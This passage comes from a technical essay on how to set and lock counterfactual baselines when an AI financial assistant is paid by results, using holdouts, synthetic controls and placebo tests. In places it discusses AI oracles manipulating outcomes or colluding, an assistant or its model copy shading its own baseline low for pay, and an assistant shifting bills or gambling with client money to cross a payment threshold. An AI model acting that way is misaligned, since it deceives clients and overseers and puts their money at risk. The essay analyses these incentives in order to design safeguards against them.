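The holdout costs clients money. In the running example, a client who goes without the assistant loses $40 a month after the assistant's share, or $480 over the year. At p = 0.1, the average loss is $48 per client. Chen and colleagues doubt that decision makers would go through with a random choice, since a manager prefers to hire the faster developer. Clients assigned to the holdout will likewise want to draw again. Following through matters because, as *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) points out, forecasters don't need to know the decision rule but do have to trust that every action has some chance of being chosen. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) gives an exception, in which the decision need not be random if forecasters report simultaneously and can't foresee it. This wouldn't help a client who always hires the assistant, since anyone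 could foresee that decision.

A holdout also lets the parties check the forecasts as a group. With 100 held-out clients and the same $20 errors, the average error has a standard error of $2. If the forecaster had shaded every baseline by $30, the check would make this obvious, and a $5 shift would probably show up too. The check can't reveal a false forecast for one client who received the assistant. The parties could also agree, when they lock the forecasts, to correct everyone's baseline by the average error in the holdout, but then they would be fixing the formula for the baseline in advance, not its value.

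### Forecasts that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, use random withholding for a different purpose. They worry that an oracle, an AI system that can only answer questions, might choose answers for their effect on people, including predictions that come true because people believe them. Their "counterfactual oracle" has a small random chance of an erasure, in which nobody sees the answer and an automated system waits for the outcome and scores it. The rest of the time, people read the answer but the oracle gets no reward. Its best answer is therefore the expected outcome in a world where nobody reads the answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) uses a causal influence diagram, as Everitt and colleagues do, to show that the oracle has no incentive to influence the world in which people read its answer, because nothing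 in that world affects its reward.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the network's prediction was public, a company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 after a public prediction of 6. The network learned only from erasures, and its error fell to zero in those cases but not on public predictions. It was predicting what profits would have been without a public prediction, which is what a baseline should predict.

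The oracle's reward has no 1/p weighting. If a system cares only about this reward, it ranks its answers the same way however rare erasures are. Rarer scoring can change the ranking for a forecaster who also takes bribes, because it lowers the expected penalty for a bad forecast without reducing the bribe.

To score a baseline this way, the parties would have to withhold both the assistant and the forecast from some clients. If a client used the assistant without reading the forecast, the outcome would include the assistant's effect, which the baseline is meant to exclude. Withholding the forecast is also worthwhile, because a client who reads that they will probably save $200 may treat that figure as a target.

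Armstrong and O'Rourke also warn against asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first oracle may anticipate this and predict a world influenced by the second one's answer. Similarly, if held-out clients can hire a rival assistant, an honest forecaster will predict their savings with the rival's help, so the contract should say whether they may do so. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasures happen only inside the model the system uses for planning. This avoids withholding anything from real people, but it would provide no real outcomes from cases without the agent to check the baseline against.

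### Forecasters with a stake

Chen and colleagues do not consider experts who have a stake in the decision beyond their scores. Such a forecaster can exploit the squared penalty, which is very small for small lies. At p = 0.1 in the example above, lowering the forecast by x dollars costs the forecaster 0.1x² in expected weighted penalties and earns the provider 0.2 × 12 × 0.9 × x = 2.16x, because nine clients in ten get the assistant. If the two cooperate, they gain most at x = $10.80, which puts the baseline at about $189. A penalty ten times as large reduces x to about $1, but it also makes an honest forecaster's losses vary ten times as widely.

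Research on electricity markets has run into the same difficulty, because consumers whom grid operators pay to use less at peak times gain by overstating their baselines. Muthirayan, Kalathil and colleagues (2017), in *Mechanism Design for Demand Response Programs*, let consumers report their own baselines and then call on a random selection of them to cut back. Consumers who aren't called pay a penalty for each kilowatt-hour by which they fall short of their report. Provided that the reward and the penalty are large enough, honesty is the best policy if the chance α of being called satisfies

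α ≤ πᵉ/(πʳ + πᵉ)

where πᵉ is the retail price of electricity and πʳ is the reward per kilowatt-hour. Overstating by one kilowatt-hour earns πʳ if the operator calls. If it doesn't, the consumer has to buy and waste a kilowatt-hour at πᵉ to match the report, or pay a penalty at least as large. With a retail price of 10 cents and a reward of 40 cents, α can be at most 20%.

This penalty applies in full from the first kilowatt-hour, but the proof assumes that consumers know exactly how much they would use. *A Minimal Incentive-based Demand Response Program With Self Reported Baseline Mechanism* (Muthirayan, Baeyens and colleagues, 2019) makes consumption uncertain and uses a squared penalty. Its scheme limits overstatement but does not eliminate it. Both papers are theoretical. The honesty condition is also much easier to meet when the paid service is rare, but clients want the assistant nearly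 all the time. If the assistant set its own baselines and worked for 90% of clients, the penalty would have to be at least $21.60 for each dollar by which a held-out client's average saving exceeded the forecast, even if savings were perfectly predictable.

Chen and colleagues (2014) describe another remedy: compensating experts for decisions they dislike, so that they no longer care which one is made. This doesn't work when the assistant forecasts its own baseline. Every extra dollar of B costs the assistant 20 cents, so the compensation would be kB. Adding that to k(W − B) gives kW, so the client again pays for the $200 they were already saving.

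The forecaster therefore has to be independent, which rules out the assistant and its developer. Someone other than the provider must choose and pay the forecaster, the fee must not depend on W − B, and the forecaster must have no influence over the held-out clients' savings. A separate copy of the assistant's model is also a problem, though a less obvious one because nobody pays it. If the developer trained the model on its revenue, the copy may have learned the same habit of forecasting low. It will probably also make the same mistakes about households. Armstrong and O'Rourke similarly warn that two oracles could collude while their rewards are unsettled, by giving answers that each look safe alone. A model from another developer seems a better choice, though nobody appears to have tested this with baselines.

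### How accurate are these forecasts?

The best test of a baseline method is to forecast cases where nobody intervened. Burlig, Knittel and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning from Schools about Energy Efficiency*, did this with hourly electricity data from 1,931 schools in Northern California, some of which had installed more efficient lighting or air conditioning. They gave each school without an upgrade a random pretend upgrade date, trained a separate model for each school and hour of the day on data from before that date, and compared the predictions with later use. After they trimmed the top and bottom 1%, the average errors centred on zero. That is reassuring for a programme that pays hundreds of schools, but individual schools' baselines can still be far off. About 70% of the models also used electricity data from at least one other school without an upgrade, so they were fixed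 formulas that took in later data from other schools, which is an easier task than making a fixed forecast.

The same study gives a reason to forecast the baseline instead of the improvement. Before the upgrades, engineers predicted how much electricity the schools would save. Burlig and colleagues estimate that the schools saved only about 60% of that amount, though the estimates range from 52% to 98% depending on the specification. A programme that paid for the predicted savings would probably have overpaid.

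Brodersen and colleagues tested their model on an advertising campaign that ran for six weeks in 95 of 190 American market regions, chosen at random. A conventional analysis estimated a gain of 84,700 clicks. Their model estimated 88,400 when it used the untreated regions as controls and 85,900 when it used only searches related to the advertiser's industry. In the untreated regions, where the true effect should have been zero, it estimated a gain of 2%, with a 95% interval from −6% to 10%. A 10% error on a $200 baseline would change the assistant's monthly pay by $4, when it should be earning $10. One household's savings are also likely to be much harder to predict than total clicks across 95 regions.

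AI systems have recently become much better at forecasting public events. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. *Foresight Arena* (2026) lists 2024 results from the ForecastBench benchmark, where the best language model without access to crowd forecasts scored 0.136, the general public scored 0.121, and superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, scored 0.096. By November 2025, *AIA Forecaster* (2025) had reported that its own system performed indistinguishably from superforecasters on the same benchmark.

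Superforecasters can be badly wrong too when conditions change quickly. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), they and AI experts both underestimated progress on AI benchmarks in an exercise from 2021 to 2023. By the second year the machine learning researchers had improved their calibration, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

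None of this shows how well an AI system would forecast a private household's savings a year ahead. The benchmark questions are mostly about public events with plenty of news coverage, and the system has no stake in the answers. Accuracy alone would be easy to test. A provider could give the forecaster old records from clients who hadn't yet hired an assistant, have it predict their savings over the following 12 months, and publish the errors before anyone signs a contract.

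## How does a synthetic control work when its formula is fixed first?

A fixed forecast doesn't reflect anything that happens after the lock. If a recession begins in the second month, the assistant's pay still depends on a comparison with $200, even if the client would now have saved only $170 without the assistant. A synthetic control avoids this by tying the baseline to similar people who don't have the assistant. Before the start, the parties lock a list of comparison groups, called donors, and a weight for each one. Each month after that, they look up what the donors saved and apply the weights to get the baseline.

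Suppose the client saved $200, $210 and $190 in the three months before the assistant started. In the same months, households in donor group A saved an average of $180, $190 and $170, and households in donor group B saved $240, $250 and $230. Neither group matches the client, but a mixture of two-thirds group A and one-third group B matches exactly:

⅔ × 180 + ⅓ × 240 = 200

⅔ × 190 + ⅓ × 250 = 210

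⅔ × 170 + ⅓ × 230 = 190

The parties lock these weights. In the recession, group A's saving falls to $150 and group B's to $210, so the baseline becomes ⅔ × 150 + ⅓ × 210 = $170. The table compares the assistant's pay at k = 0.2 under this formula and under a fixed forecast of $200, assuming that, without the assistant, the client's saving would have moved with the donors'.

| Situation | Group A saves | Group B saves | Client saves | Pay, fixed forecast | Pay, fixed formula |
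|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recession, assistant adds $30 | $150 | $210 | $200 | $0 | $6 |
| Recession, assistant idle | $150 | $210 | $170 | −$6 | $0 |
| Boom, assistant adds $30 | $210 | $270 | $260 | $12 | $6 |
| Boom, assistant idle | $210 | $270 | $230 | $6 | $0 |

If the forecast is the baseline, an idle assistant in a boom earns more than a useful one in a recession. The formula avoids this because the assistant earns $6 whenever it adds $30, and nothing if it adds no value.

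The formula removes only the shocks that the client shares with the donors. If the client gets a raise, the donors' savings don't change, so the assistant still profits from the raise, as it would under a fixed forecast. Suppose shared shocks have a standard deviation of $40 a month and personal ones $30. If they are independent, the total standard deviation is $50. A perfect synthetic control would remove the $40 and leave the $30. An idle assistant with a floor on its pay would then expect about $2.40 a month from luck, compared with $4 before.

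The gain is much larger for groups. In the average of 100 clients, independent personal shocks shrink to a standard deviation of $3, so nearly all the remaining variation is shared. *Synthetic Controls in Action* (Abadie and Vives-i-Bastida, 2022) advises using the method on aggregate series because averaging reduces the noise. The method would probably work better for an assistant that an employer provides to its whole staff than for one household's assistant.

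### The algorithm

The general method has four steps.

1. Collect the client's monthly savings over the reference window, along with other figures that help predict saving, such as income and household size. Collect the same data for the possible donors.
2. Choose the donor pool. Donors must not have the assistant, and the assistant must not affect their savings (a later section discusses what happens if it does).
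3. Find the weights that make the mixture of donors as similar as possible to the client over the reference window.
4. In each month after the start, multiply each donor's saving by its weight and add up the results to get B.

For the third step, let Xₕ be the client's value for predictor h, and Xₕⱼ donor j's value for the same predictor. The past months' savings can themselves be predictors. The weights wⱼ are the ones that minimise

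Σₕ vₕ(Xₕ − Σⱼ wⱼXₕⱼ)²

subject to wⱼ ≥ 0 for every donor and Σⱼ wⱼ = 1. If Dⱼₜ is what donor j saves in month t, the baseline after the start is

Bₜ = Σⱼ wⱼDⱼₜ

The constants vₕ determine how much it matters to match each predictor. A simple choice is to set each constant to the inverse of its predictor's variance, so that income doesn't dominate just because its numbers are larger. *Using Synthetic Controls* (Abadie, 2021) also describes choosing the constants by a test on past data. The analyst splits the reference window in two, computes donor weights from the first half for each candidate set of constants, and picks the set whose weights best predict the client's savings in the second half.

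The two restrictions on the weights keep the baseline within the donors' range. Suppose another client saves $300, $310 and $290. A weight of 2 on group B and −1 on group A fits these figures exactly, since 2 × 240 − 180 = 300. But the baseline would lie outside anything either group has experienced, and a $10 mistake in group B's figure would move it by $20. Under the restrictions, the closest mixture is group B alone, which is $60 too low, so everyone can see before signing that these donors don't suit this client.

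Under these restrictions, most donors usually get a weight of zero. This is convenient for a contract, because a client can check the three or four groups that remain and object if one is nothing like their household.

None of the first three steps uses data from after the start, so the parties can publish the weights the day before the assistant begins work. Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller count this among the method's advantages for research in *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies*, because an analyst can design a study without knowing how each decision will affect its conclusions. In a pay contract, nobody can pick the weights after seeing which would pay the assistant most. An analyst can still try many donor pools before the lock, and the next section covers what the lock must include to limit this.

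The result from the fixed forecast also holds here. B now changes from month to month, but nothing the assistant does for the client changes it, as long as the assistant can't affect the donors.

### California's tobacco programme

The best-known application is to Proposition 99, a large tobacco control programme that California adopted in 1988. Abadie and colleagues compared California with a weighted average of other states, because a comparison with its own past would have included the effects of anything else that changed smoking over the following decade. According to Mendez's *Six Ways to Evaluate a Policy using R*, the data cover 39 states, including California, in every year from 1970 to 2000, so there were up to 38 donors and nearly two decades of data from before the programme.

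Abadie and colleagues estimate that in 2000 Californians bought about 26 fewer packs of cigarettes per person than they would have without the programme. If the state had paid a contractor by this measure, the contractor would have earned its share of those 26 packs per resident for that year, and nothing for any decline that also occurred in the donor states.

Nobody fixed the formula in advance in this case. The study appeared in 2010, a decade after the last year in its data, so it shows what a synthetic control can estimate but not how reliable one is when money depends on it. The estimate seems fairly robust to how the weights are chosen. *A Design-Based Perspective on Synthetic Control Methods* (Bottmer, Imbens and colleagues, 2021) applied a different weighting rule to the same data and got a similar result.

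### Why a match might last

A mixture that matched the client in the past is useful only if it would have continued to match. Abadie and colleagues justify expecting this with a model of what each unit's outcome would be without treatment. For household j in month t, it is

δₜ + θₜZⱼ + λₜμⱼ + εⱼₜ

Here δₜ is anything that affects every household equally, such as a rise in food prices. Zⱼ lists the household's recorded traits, such as income, μⱼ lists its unrecorded traits, such as job security, and εⱼₜ is luck. The coefficients θₜ and λₜ set how much these traits matter in a given month. For example, job security might hardly affect saving in ordinary months but affect it a great deal in a recession.

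If the weights reproduce the client's recorded and unrecorded traits, the baseline is right on average in every later month, however δₜ, θₜ and λₜ change. The weights can't be matched to job security directly if it isn't recorded, but a mixture of donors is unlikely to keep tracking the client's savings over a long window of good and bad months unless its job security is similar. In a short or noisy window, the match may be luck, which is one way the model can fail.

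The three-month example is too short for this. Groups A and B differ by $60 in every month, so the weights depend only on how much the client saves, and we can't tell from the data which group the client would resemble in a recession. If group A is mostly renters and group B mostly homeowners, a recession might hit one much harder than the other. The formula would still give group A two-thirds of the weight, based only on the size of the client's savings.

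### Matched groups and difference-in-differences

Economists compared treated places with untreated ones long before synthetic controls. Abadie cites a study of New Jersey's minimum wage that compared fast-food jobs there with those in neighbouring Pennsylvania. A study of the Mariel boatlift, which brought many Cubans to Miami in 1980, compared unemployment in Miami with the average of four other American cities. Both studies follow the steps above, with weights the researcher picks directly. Pennsylvania gets a weight of 1, and each of the four cities gets ¼.

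A matched comparison group puts all the weight on the donor or donors most similar to the client. In the running example, that is group A, which saves $20 a month less than the client. With group A's unadjusted figures as the baseline, an idle assistant would earn 0.2 × $20 = $4 a month.

Difference-in-differences corrects for such gaps. It usually gives every donor the same weight, then adds a constant equal to the client's average minus the donors' average over the reference window. Groups A and B averaged $210 in that window and the client averaged $200, so the constant is −$10. In the recession the two groups average $180, so the baseline is $170. The parties can lock the constant along with the weights, so this formula is fixed too.

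The table gives the baseline under each method for two recessions. In the first, both groups save $30 less. In the second, group A saves $45 less, or $135, while group B still saves $240.

| Method | Weight on A | Weight on B | Constant | Baseline if both groups fall | Baseline if only A falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic control | ⅔ | ⅓ | none | $170 | $170 |
| Nearest match | 1 | 0 | none | $150 | $135 |
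| Nearest match, adjusted for the gap | 1 | 0 | +$20 | $170 | $155 |
| Simple average | ½ | ½ | none | $180 | $187.50 |
| Difference-in-differences | ½ | ½ | −$10 | $170 | $177.50 |

The three methods that match the client's level before the start agree when the groups move together. Otherwise, even the choice among them changes the assistant's pay by up to $4.50 a month, and the right choice depends on how similar the client is to each group. Difference-in-differences assumes that λₜ never changes, so unrecorded traits create a constant gap between households. A synthetic control allows the importance of those traits to vary, but it needs a window long enough to find weights that reflect them.

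Bottmer and colleagues tested how much this matters with 40 years of data on American states. They pretended that each state in turn had received a treatment in one of the last 20 years, estimated the effect from the other states, and measured how far the estimate was from the true effect of zero. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) for average log wages, where 0.05 is roughly 5%.

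| Method | 50 states | 10 states | 5 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average of the other states | 0.105 | 0.122 | 0.144 |
| Difference-in-differences | 0.063 | 0.066 | 0.055 |
| Synthetic control | 0.051 | 0.070 | 0.079 |

The synthetic control was more accurate than difference-in-differences when there were many possible donors and less accurate when there were few. For the unemployment rate, all three methods had nearly the same error. Every estimate used at least 20 years of earlier data, far more than a household contract is likely to have.

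Difference-in-differences seems the better choice when the window is short, the donors are few and everyone's savings tend to rise and fall together. It also works for the client who saves $300, whom no mixture of the two groups can match. With a constant of +$90, it gives the right baseline of $270 in a recession that hits everyone equally. A synthetic control is better when the donors follow different trends and there is enough past data to show which one the client follows. In simulations of this kind, Abadie and Vives-i-Bastida found that it did much better than a simple average.

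Matching individual households makes more sense when there are thousands of donors and detailed records. A close match avoids averaging very different households, which can mislead if saving doesn't change steadily with their traits. The Tax Policy Center's *The Synthetic Control Method as a Tool* accordingly lists an approximately linear relationship between the predictors and the outcome as one of the method's conditions. However, with only one matched household, any chance event there affects the whole baseline. If its boiler breaks down and the repair reduces its saving, the baseline falls and the assistant is paid for the difference.

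Analysts can also combine the methods. Bottmer and colleagues discuss a variant that chooses weights as a synthetic control does but also adds a constant, so the mixture has to match only the pattern of the client's savings, not their level.

### Choosing who gets the agent and who is compared with them

So far, the client has been given and only the donors had to be chosen. When a provider introduces an assistant gradually, the parties can choose both. Abadie and Zhao (2022), in *Synthetic Controls for Experimental Design*, describe a ride-sharing company that wants to test a new pay plan for drivers. If half the drivers in a city get the plan, they may work longer hours and take rides from the other half, which would spoil the comparison. Giving the plan to a whole city and comparing that city with others would be better, but the company then has to choose the city.

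If the company picks a city at random, the estimate is right on average over all possible draws. But the company draws only once, and if that city is unlike all the others, the error can be large.

Abadie and Zhao choose the treated cities by optimisation instead. Each city gets a treated weight wⱼ and a control weight vⱼ (not the predictor constants above). Both sets of weights are non-negative and sum to one, and no city can have a positive weight in both. If Xⱼ is the list of city j's predictors and X̄ is the average over all the cities, the basic design minimises

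‖X̄ − Σⱼ wⱼXⱼ‖² + ‖X̄ − Σⱼ vⱼXⱼ‖²

The first term makes the treated cities resemble the country as a whole, and the second does the same for the control cities. Cities with a positive treated weight get the plan, and the company can limit how many cities it treats. The estimated effect is the weighted outcome in the treated cities minus the weighted outcome in the control cities.

In 1,000 simulated experiments with 15 units, the synthetic control design had an average absolute error of 0.94 with up to seven treated units, compared with 2.87 under random assignment and a simple difference in means. With one treated unit, the errors were 2.93 and 5.73. These simulations used data from the same kind of linear model that the design assumes. When the data followed a non-linear model, the error of the basic design, which doesn't limit the number of treated units, roughly doubled from 0.96 to 1.99.

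The basic design estimates the effect on the whole country, but an agent's pay should depend on what it did for the clients it served. Abadie and Zhao's second version fits this purpose better because its second term measures the gap between the treated and control groups instead of the gap between the control group and the country. A multiplier, β, sets the weight on this gap. In the non-linear simulations, setting β to 100 cut the error in the estimated effect on treated units from 2.31 to 1.14.

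For a pay contract, these designs also stop the provider from picking clients whose baselines look too low. If the clients are branches of a credit union, for example, a locked formula selects them using records made before the start. But a formula that selects for close matches tends to leave out unusual branches, so the contract produces no evidence about how well the assistant works in them.

The parties can restore some randomness while keeping the groups matched. Abadie and Zhao note that swapping the treated and control groups in a solution to the basic problem gives an equally good solution, as long as the limit on treated units allows the swap. The parties could therefore fix both groups first, then toss a coin to decide which one gets the assistant. This would stop a provider from steering the assistant towards a group that it privately expects to do well. With thousands of separate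 clients, though, the ordinary lottery described in the previous section is simpler and balances the groups well enough.

### What random assignment reveals about bias

Most arguments for synthetic controls start from a model of outcomes like the one with δₜ and λₜ. Bottmer and colleagues instead treat the outcomes as fixed, whatever produced them, and assume only that the treatment is assigned at random. They find that the standard synthetic control is generally biased even with random assignment.

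Their example has three states, but it works equally well with three households that save $150, $200 and $250 before the start. One of them, chosen by lot, will get the assistant. If the middle household is chosen, its synthetic control is the average of the other two. If either of the others is chosen, the best match is the middle household alone. Over the three possible draws, the middle household is treated once but has a total donor weight of 2.

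Suppose the assistant does nothing, and the middle household happens to save $30 more than before. If that household has the assistant, the estimated effect is +$30. If either of the others has it, the estimate is −$30, because their baseline rose. The average over the three draws is −$10, so an idle assistant loses $2 a month on average. If the middle household happens to save $30 less instead, the idle assistant gains $2 a month on average.

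Bottmer and colleagues remove the bias by requiring every unit to count as a donor exactly as much as it counts as a treated unit. With three households, each one's baseline is the plain average of the other two. The middle household's extra $30 produces errors of +$30, −$15 and −$15, which average to zero. With more units, the rule still allows useful weights. In the log-wage test, their version with this rule and an added constant had typical errors of 0.053, 0.061 and 0.057 with 50, 10 and 5 states. It did about as well as the best method in each case.

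The bias was small in their data. With ten states it was −0.007, compared with a typical error of 0.051. They also construct cases where the bias is nearly as large as the outcomes allow, so a small bias in one dataset doesn't guarantee a small bias in another.

This matters most when a lottery decides who gets the assistant, as in a randomised holdout. The held-out clients would also make good donors, because they wanted the assistant and missed it by chance. Donors who never signed up may differ from clients in ways no record shows, such as having just decided to save more. When clients choose the assistant themselves, the proof of unbiasedness doesn't apply, and the parties have to rely on the model of outcomes instead.

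### Placebo tests

There is always some gap between the client and its synthetic control, so the parties need to know how large a gap to expect when the assistant does nothing. A placebo test estimates this by applying the same method to cases where nobody intervened.

In one version of the test, the analyst pretends that each donor in turn received the treatment, builds a synthetic control for it from the other donors, and records the gap between the two. If the treated unit's gap is larger than nearly all of these, chance is an unlikely explanation. With California and 38 other states there are 39 gaps, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/39, or about 2.6%. With only groups A and B as donors, the smallest possible p-value is 1/3, which is too large for the test to be of any use.

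This version treats every unit as equally likely to have received the treatment. Bottmer and colleagues show that the usual estimate of uncertainty from such placebos can be too high or too low, even when a lottery assigns the treatment. In their test with 20 states, the estimate for the standard synthetic control was 0.0521, very close to the true value of 0.0518. Abadie and Zhao can't use this version for their designs because an optimiser picked the treated units, so the units weren't all equally likely to be treated.

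An analyst can instead run the placebo test over time, leaving some months before the start out of the calculation of the weights. These months are called blank periods. Since nobody had the assistant then, any gap in a blank period is an error of the method. Suppose the gaps in three blank months are +$8, −$12 and +$5, and the gaps in the first two paid months are +$30 and +$25. Of the ten possible pairs of these five months, the paid pair has the largest average absolute gap, $27.50, so the p-value is 1/10.

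More months make smaller p-values possible. In Abadie and Zhao's main simulation, with five blank and five treated periods, there are 252 ways to choose five of the ten periods, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.4%. When the treatment had no effect, the test at the 5% level gave a false alarm in about 5% of simulations, as it should. When there was an effect, the basic design detected it in 92% of simulations, but that fell to 64% with only one treated unit.

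A pay contract should use a one-sided version of the test, which Abadie and Zhao also allow for. If the test uses absolute gaps, an assistant that makes the client $30 worse off produces as strong a result as one that makes the client $30 better off. The test is exact only if the effects of unrecorded traits vary randomly in the same way in the paid months as in the blank months. Changes that affect everyone equally, such as higher food prices, don't affect the test, because they cancel when the analyst subtracts the baseline from the client's saving. But a recession that hits people in insecure jobs could make the test unreliable. The test is still approximately right if the fitting window is long enough.

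### From an interval to a payment threshold

The parties can also use blank months to build a prediction interval, a range that should contain the no-agent outcome with a stated probability. Suppose there are 19 blank months. If the assistant does nothing and a paid month is like the blank ones, the gap in that month is equally likely to take any rank from 1st to 20th among the 20 gaps. It therefore has a 2/20, or 10%, chance of exceeding the second-largest blank gap. If that second-largest gap is $64, the client's saving would exceed B + $64 by luck in one month in ten. The parties can lock $64 as a threshold and pay only for savings above it.

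Only a contract with a floor needs a threshold, because without a floor good and bad luck cancel out. Once saving passes the threshold, the assistant can receive its share of either the whole gain or only the part above the threshold. The table gives average monthly pay at k = 0.2, assuming the gaps are normally distributed with a standard deviation of $50. It compares settling every month with settling once a year on the average gap. If the errors are independent, settling once a year lowers the 10% threshold to about $18.50 a month.

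| Payment rule | Monthly, idle | Monthly, adds $50 | Yearly, idle | Yearly, adds $50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | $0 | $10.00 | $0 | $10.00 |
| Floor at zero | $3.99 | $10.83 | $1.15 | $10.00 |
| Share of the whole gain past the threshold | $1.75 | $7.73 | $0.51 | $9.96 |
| Share of the part above the threshold | $0.47 | $2.74 | $0.14 | $6.31 |

A monthly threshold greatly reduces what a useful assistant earns, because one month's results are too noisy to show a $50 gain reliably. With yearly settlement, paying for the whole gain past the threshold looks close to ideal, since an idle assistant gets about $6 a year and a useful one nearly $120.

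But under this rule, the assistant's pay jumps from nothing to $44.40 when the client's total gain reaches $222 (12 × $18.50). If the gain is a dollar short of that in December, the assistant can earn $44.40 by moving one small bill into January. If it is $150 short, the assistant has a reason to gamble with the client's money.

Paying only for the part above the threshold removes the jump. The parties can make up for the lower pay by raising the assistant's share. At a share of k = 0.32, an assistant that adds $50 a month again earns about $10, and an idle one earns about 22 cents. The client keeps all of the first $18.50 a month and 68% of anything beyond it. As under any floor, an assistant that is below the threshold late in the year still has some reason to gamble.

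The yearly figures all assume that errors are independent from month to month. If the weights are wrong and the baseline is $20 too low in every month, averaging over a year doesn't remove the error, and an idle assistant would pass the $18.50 threshold in about 54% of years. The blank months offer some protection, because an error that predates the start will show up as a positive average gap. If the average gap over 19 blank months is $20, the parties can change the donors or add a constant before they lock the formula.

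## What must be locked, and how is the lock enforced?

The lock has to cover every choice that can change the pay. If the contract locks only the donor weights, or only the 12 monthly forecasts, the assistant's provider could argue later that saving includes pension contributions, or that a bad month with a lost bank statement shouldn't count. The table lists ten of these choices, with an example of what the provider could do if the contract left each one open and what it would gain at k = 0.2.

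| Left open | What the provider could do | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare measure | Count the employer's $40 pension contribution in W but not in B | $8 a month |
| Data source | Switch from bank statements to its own app, which misses $30 a month of cash spending | $6 a month |
| Reference window | Use the past quarter ($180) instead of the past year ($200) | $4 a month |
| Donor pool | Drop group B after a recession, so that the baseline is $150 instead of $170 | $4 a month |
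| Predictors | Match on income instead of past saving, which raises group A's weight from ⅔ to ⅚ and lowers the recession baseline to $160 | $2 a month |
| Weights or code | Move all the weight to group A after only that group's saving falls, so that the baseline is $135 instead of $170 | $7 a month |
| Missing-data rule | Leave out a month with a lost statement, in which the client saved only $80 | $24 once |
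| Horizon | End the contract in November because December will be $50 below baseline | $10 once |
| Payment formula | Apply the floor monthly instead of yearly, while doing nothing | about $34 a year |
| Conditions for revision | Reopen a $200 forecast in a recession but keep it in a boom | $6 a month in the recession |

The economist Benjamin Olken proposed testing whether a plan is specific enough by giving it to two programmers separately and seeing whether both can prepare the data without asking questions and get the same answer. The parties to a contract can run this test before the start by having two people compute the baseline for the reference window from the documents alone. If their figures differ, the lock is incomplete.

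In *Pre-Analysis Plans*, Ofosu and Posner (2021) applied Olken's test to 195 plans that social scientists registered between 2011 and 2016. They found that 77% of the plans defined the main outcome clearly and 68% gave the exact statistical model. But only 25% explained how the researchers would handle missing data, and 8% covered outliers. In 44% of plans, the number of control variables was unclear. A contract written with the same care would probably define saving well enough but have no rule for a missing bank statement.

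Planning for every contingency takes a lot of work, so some research groups adopt default rules for anything a plan doesn't cover. Only 3% of the plans relied on such rules, however. A provider with thousands of clients could use default rules too, which would also stop it from tailoring the rules to each client.

These choices can reverse a result. *Identification Design* (2025) cites an evaluation by Casey, Glennerster and Miguel, who showed that without their registered plan they could have chosen analyses that found either a positive or a negative effect on local institutions.

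### How far an unlocked formula can bend the result

Ferman, Pinto and Possebom (2018) measured how much freedom comes from choosing the predictors alone, one row of the table, in *Cherry Picking with Synthetic Controls*. They simulated 10,000 datasets of 20 units each, in which the treatment had no effect, and built seven synthetic controls for the treated unit in each dataset. The seven differed only in which past outcomes they matched: all of them, the first three-quarters, the first half, the odd periods, the even periods, the average, or the first, middle and last values.

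A placebo test on each version gives a false alarm 5% of the time. With 12 periods of past data, an analyst who tried all seven versions would find at least one "significant" effect in about 14% of datasets. If the seven results were independent, the figure would be 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%. The versions therefore overlap a good deal, but they differ enough to nearly triple the rate of false alarms.

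A longer window doesn't solve this, as the rate was still 13% to 14.5% with 400 periods. Ferman and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, versions that match more and more past outcomes as the window grows end up with the same weights. The last two versions match only an average or three values, however long the window is, and leaving them out greatly reduces the problem when there is plenty of data. A contract should therefore require matching on many past months of saving. Published studies vary widely in how many past outcomes they match. The California tobacco study matched cigarette sales in only 3 of the 19 years before the programme, though Ferman and colleagues stress that they are not accusing anyone of searching for a result. They also cite work showing that the estimate can change with the software or the order of the rows in the dataset, so the parties should lock the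 code and the data file as well as the equations.

A provider benefits from a low baseline whether or not the result is statistically significant. If seven formulas had independent errors with a standard deviation of $10, the lowest baseline would be about $13.50 too low on average, which is worth $2.70 a month to the provider. Locking the formula before the start removes most of this advantage, because nobody has seen the donors' later results yet. Researchers often can't do this, because the post-intervention data already exist when they begin the study.

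### Fabricated baselines

Someone willing to cheat can do much better than search. Wheeler (2026), in *Faking synthetic control estimates*, shows how to produce any baseline. He discloses that an AI system wrote the code and the draft. His example estimates the effect of a new district attorney on thefts in Los Angeles, using 47 months of data from before the change and 577 other police agencies as possible donors.

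An honest analyst fits the weights only to the months before the change. Wheeler replaced the later Los Angeles figures with the path he wanted the baseline to take, then fitted the weights to the whole period. He did this once for each conclusion somebody might want. Each fabricated baseline matches the real data before the change and follows the invented path afterwards.

| Version | Fit before the change (R²) | Estimated effect on thefts |
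|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.954 | +18.0% |
| Fake, no effect | 0.913 | 0.0% |
| Fake, increase | 0.924 | +23.2% |
| Fake, decrease | 0.872 | −19.5% |

The honest version fits slightly better, but a reader wouldn't know how good a fit was possible. With a looser setting, the fake increase reached 0.973. Publishing the weights afterwards doesn't help either, because the fake weights reproduce the fake baseline. Wheeler multiplied them by the public donor data and recovered that baseline to 13 decimal places. Only re-estimating the weights from the earlier months would expose the fraud, and that requires the exact donor pool, data version, settings and software version, any of which the original analyst can dispute later.

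The trick depends on knowing the donors' later figures, so it fails if the parties publish the weights before those figures exist. This is a good reason to lock the weights' numerical values, along with the code that produced them. The trick was unusually easy for Wheeler because he had hundreds of donors and used a method whose weights don't have to sum to one; it would be much harder with two donor groups.

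The honest estimate would have been unreliable even with a lock. It ranged from about 5% to 18%, depending on the donor pool and on whether Wheeler used theft counts or rates. When he pretended the change had happened in December 2018, he found a 4% fall in thefts in a year with no relevant change.

### Registry, custodian, time stamp and hash

The parties can enforce the lock in six steps.

1. They put everything in the first table into one file: the terms, a copy of the reference data, the code and its software versions, and the resulting weights or forecasts.
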